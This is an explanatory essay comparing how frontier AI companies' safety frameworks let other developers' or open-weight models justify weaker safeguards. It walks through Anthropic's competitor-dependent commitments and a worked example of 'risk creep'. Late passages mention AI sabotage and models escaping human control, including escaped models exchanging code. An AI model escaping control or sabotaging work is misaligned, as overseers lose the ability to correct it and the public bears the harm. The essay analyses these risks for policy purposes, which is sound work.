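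When Google DeepMind decides whether a model's safeguards against misuse are good enough, its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company consider whether another public model is equally capable and less well protected. The framework does not list that factor for risks from models that undermine human control or greatly speed up AI research. It also lets the company guard a model's weights less strictly if public models with similar abilities have weaker security.

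Meta has moved away from such comparisons. Under its February 2025 framework, a model was critically dangerous only if some catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model." If two available models could each enable the same attack, neither would meet that test. In April 2026, Meta announced a replacement, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Under the new framework, a model needs safeguards if it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, even if other models could too. Meta kept the older idea as one way for a model to reach its highest risk level, which applies if the model would "uniquely enable" an attack.

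Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) brings in open models earlier, when Microsoft decides how dangerous a model is. Microsoft considers what the model adds beyond existing tools, including "currently available open-weights models". In its February 2025 framework, Amazon looked for material help beyond public research and existing tools, such as internet search. Williams and colleagues note that "existing tools" might include other companies' models.

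These policies mix two kinds of baseline. A fixed baseline stays at a chosen date or level, while a moving baseline rises whenever somebody releases a better model.

| Company | Baseline for deciding whether a model is dangerous | How other developers' models count |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Fixed: tools available in 2021, for biology and chemistry | Can justify weaker safeguards, on conditions |
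| Google DeepMind | Fixed: a world without generative AI, for misuse | Can make misuse safeguards easier to approve |
| Meta | Mostly fixed: a world without general-purpose AI | Inform its estimate of the remaining risk |
| Microsoft | Partly moving: includes current open-weight models | Already part of the baseline |
| Amazon (2025) | Unclear: existing public research and tools | May count as existing tools |

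OpenAI and Google use a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous, but they allow the baseline to move when deciding how much protection the model needs. If ten open-weight developers matched a biology model that had crossed OpenAI's threshold, the model would still be above the threshold, but OpenAI could require weaker safeguards for it.

### What Anthropic promises if its competitors do the same

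Anthropic's policy once had a clause much like OpenAI's. The first version, in 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer coming close to causing a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect in July.

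Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the company won't commit to following its strongest recommendations on its own because the overall risk depends on every developer. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued without them, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

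Appendix A contains three promises that depend on what competitors do. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research.

- **If Anthropic is ahead.** Suppose Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
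- **If competitors have strong safety measures.** Suppose Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.
- **If a competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt a significantly better safeguard at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it. This applies to other models too, but Anthropic won't necessarily delay anything.

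The first promise is close to a lead-only hold by a single company. But Anthropic has to be ahead of every competitor, including OpenAI and Google, so this lead will usually be shorter than the closed frontier's lead over open models. The second promise fails if one competitor close to that level cannot make the safety argument. An open-weight developer would struggle to make that argument because anyone can remove its model's safeguards.

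Anthropic's danger thresholds cover known and new chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research, and neither promise is about hacking. Appendix A therefore did not require the company to restrict Mythos Preview, although Anthropic says there that it may take precautions in other cases.

Some of Anthropic's safeguards no longer depend on what competitors do. If a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its current protections, including classifiers. An open-weight model with the same ability would not end that promise, though it might have under the 2024 clause.

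Anthropic can still use other developers' models to justify going ahead when it considers the whole industry's risk high. It must then publish what it knows about its competitors, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to encourage regulation. If the comparison was a major factor in the decision, Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

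Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to plan for strong future safeguards, which it could lower if others lagged. It now starts with weaker requirements and strengthens them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. Under either policy, an unguarded open model gives Anthropic a reason to settle for weaker safeguards.

Williams and Freund still think Anthropic was right to drop promises it probably wouldn't have kept. They argue that an escape clause encourages a company to claim that its marginal risk is small even when it isn't. They also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything like its new risk reports.

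### Why unmatched safeguards may do little

The companies have a reasonable point. If a closed model refuses to help a criminal who then downloads an equally good open one, the refusal prevents nothing. Google DeepMind says that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. Safeguards also cost money and get in the way of honest users, as Hugging Face's staff found after the July break-in. Williams and colleagues accept that it seems reasonable to scale back safeguards when a similar model has weaker ones.

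The argument works best for protecting weights against theft, because a thief who can download an equally capable model gains little by stealing one. According to Williams and colleagues, Commitment 6, the security section of the European Union's code of practice, appears to let companies compare their models with open ones for this purpose. They find it less clear whether the code allows the same comparison for safety measures, such as refusals and monitoring.

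There is good reason to treat protections against theft differently from refusals. Someone able to steal and run a frontier model could probably download and run an open one, but a closed chatbot's refusals also affect millions of people who would never steal or download a model.

Other industries also judge risk by comparison, but usually against a higher standard than the least careful competitor. In European rail and other transport, the GAMAB principle, from the French for "globally at least as good", requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. The closest parallel they find is biological research, where one more laboratory working on a virus that others already study may add little risk,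 but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

### How a company can misjudge the comparison

To relax a safeguard without increasing risk, a company has to make three judgements, and Williams and colleagues think it could easily get any of them wrong. One is whether the other model is dangerous enough. This is difficult to establish even for a company's own models, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4.

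Another developer may also overstate its model's abilities, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2's coding. A company that relied on such a claim without checking it could relax its safeguards too early.

The company then has to show that the other model is less well protected. Developers keep some safeguards secret, and outsiders can't discover all of them by watching how a model behaves. Two developers can use different methods and get equally good results. A company may also overrate its own protections and underrate a rival's.

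These first two judgements are easier to make about an open-weight model, because a company can download it, test it for as long as needed, and assume that a determined attacker will remove its safeguards. GovAI's worries about missing information therefore apply more to comparisons with competitors' closed models.

The effect on overall risk is hard to judge in either case, because some bad actors won't switch to the other model and others may gain from combining the two. An attacker might use an open model for steps that a closed model refuses, and the stronger closed model for difficult steps that look innocent. Without its safeguards, the closed model could help with both. According to Williams and colleagues, the companies' frameworks do not explain how the companies would make any of these judgements.

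Even accurate judgements could lower standards across the industry. If every company compares itself with the least careful developer, one release can prompt several others to relax their safeguards at once. This is harder to reverse after an open-weight release because nobody can recall published weights, whereas a closed competitor can restore its safeguards and bring the baseline back down.

Standards can also slip gradually when several companies each add a little risk and nobody tracks the total. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned of this "risk creep" in June 2025 and suggested that common practices might help. Williams and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what those practices should be.

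### Four small decisions

An example with invented numbers shows how the increases add up. Suppose a closed model can write convincing phishing emails, find security flaws, turn flaws into working exploits, and carry out a whole attack. Its developer has a separate safeguard for each skill and a rule of keeping any safeguard whose removal would add more than 3 units of harm a month. At first, removing any one safeguard would add 10 units.

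Every four months, somebody publishes an unguarded open-weight model with one more of the skills. Attackers then use that model to do 8 of the 10 units of harm, whatever the closed developer does. The other 2 units would come from people who would misuse the closed product but not switch to the open one. With the best open model as the baseline, removing the safeguard now adds only 2 units a month, which is below the limit, so the developer removes it.

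With a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, the developer ignores the new open models when it applies the rule. It still counts 10 units of harm for each skill, so it keeps all four safeguards.

| Month | Monthly harm from open models | Added by the closed model, moving baseline | Added by the closed model, fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
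| 12 | 24 | 6 | 0 |
| 16 | 32 | 8 | 0 |

By month 16, total harm is 40 units a month with the moving baseline and 32 with the fixed one. Most of the harm would happen anyway, as the companies say, but the closed model adds 8 units a month. That is more than twice the developer's own limit, even though no single decision broke the rule.

The developer could keep the moving baseline and still avoid this by counting all its past decisions against one limit. Removing the first safeguard would use 2 of the 3 units. Removing a second would bring the total to 4, so the developer could remove only one. It could choose to remove the safeguard that caused honest users the most trouble.

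The example also assumes that the developer compares the right skills. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but not at exploiting them. A developer that treated hacking as a single skill might have removed its safeguards against both. In the example, removing the exploit safeguard too early could add close to 10 units of harm a month instead of 2. OpenAI's clause covers a whole "capability area", so OpenAI itself would need to distinguish between the skills within each area.

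A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. As it ages, a developer blocks more and more help that people can easily get elsewhere. It is also the wrong measure for deciding when to end a hold, because that decision depends on what people can already download. A developer could reasonably use the best open model to decide when to end a hold and a fixed baseline to decide which safeguards to keep.

### After the hold ends

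A lead-only agreement could make dropping safeguards more tempting. Suppose a company holds back a model for four months because its safeguards aren't ready, and finishes them just as an open-weight model catches up. With a moving baseline, the company might conclude that it no longer needs the safeguards it just built. In the running example, the hold avoided 32 units of harm. If the closed model, released without safeguards, then adds 2 units a month, it cancels that benefit after 16 months.

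The signatories could prevent this by agreeing that an open release ends the hold but not the safeguards. Keeping the safeguards would lose them far less money than extending the hold, because they could still sell the model. Defenders who need fewer restrictions could apply for exceptions. Anthropic already lists classifier exemptions for trusted users among its biological and chemical protections. Similar exemptions from the hacking safeguards would help investigators like those at Hugging Face without removing the safeguards for everyone.

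After an open release, the value of a safeguard on a closed model depends on whom it is meant to stop. A criminal group with its own servers can switch to the open model, so blocking the group from the closed one probably achieves little. The safeguard is more useful against someone who would type a dangerous request into a familiar app and give up if the app refused.

A matching open model makes almost no difference to the accidental harm a closed model causes. Williams and colleagues mention bad health advice, help with suicide attempts, and "AI psychosis", a term for severe effects on users' mental health. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chatbot seriously harms one user in a million each month. An open model with 5 million users would harm 5 people a month. An equally risky closed product with 500 million users would harm 500, whether or not the open one existed. The risk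 to each user is the same, so a company that compared only the models' behaviour would find no marginal risk in the closed product, even though it harms far more people.

Risks from models escaping human control also add up. If one poorly guarded model has a 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is 1.99%, assuming they are independent. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might make each other more dangerous, for example by exchanging code. Google's policy is sensible here because it considers other developers' models when judging misuse but doesn't list them as a factor for loss of control.

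Companies may also have a legal reason to keep their safeguards. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's owner could say the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable. An AI company that removed a safeguard because an open model lacked one might face a similar claim, and installing the safeguard would have shown that the company knew about the risk.
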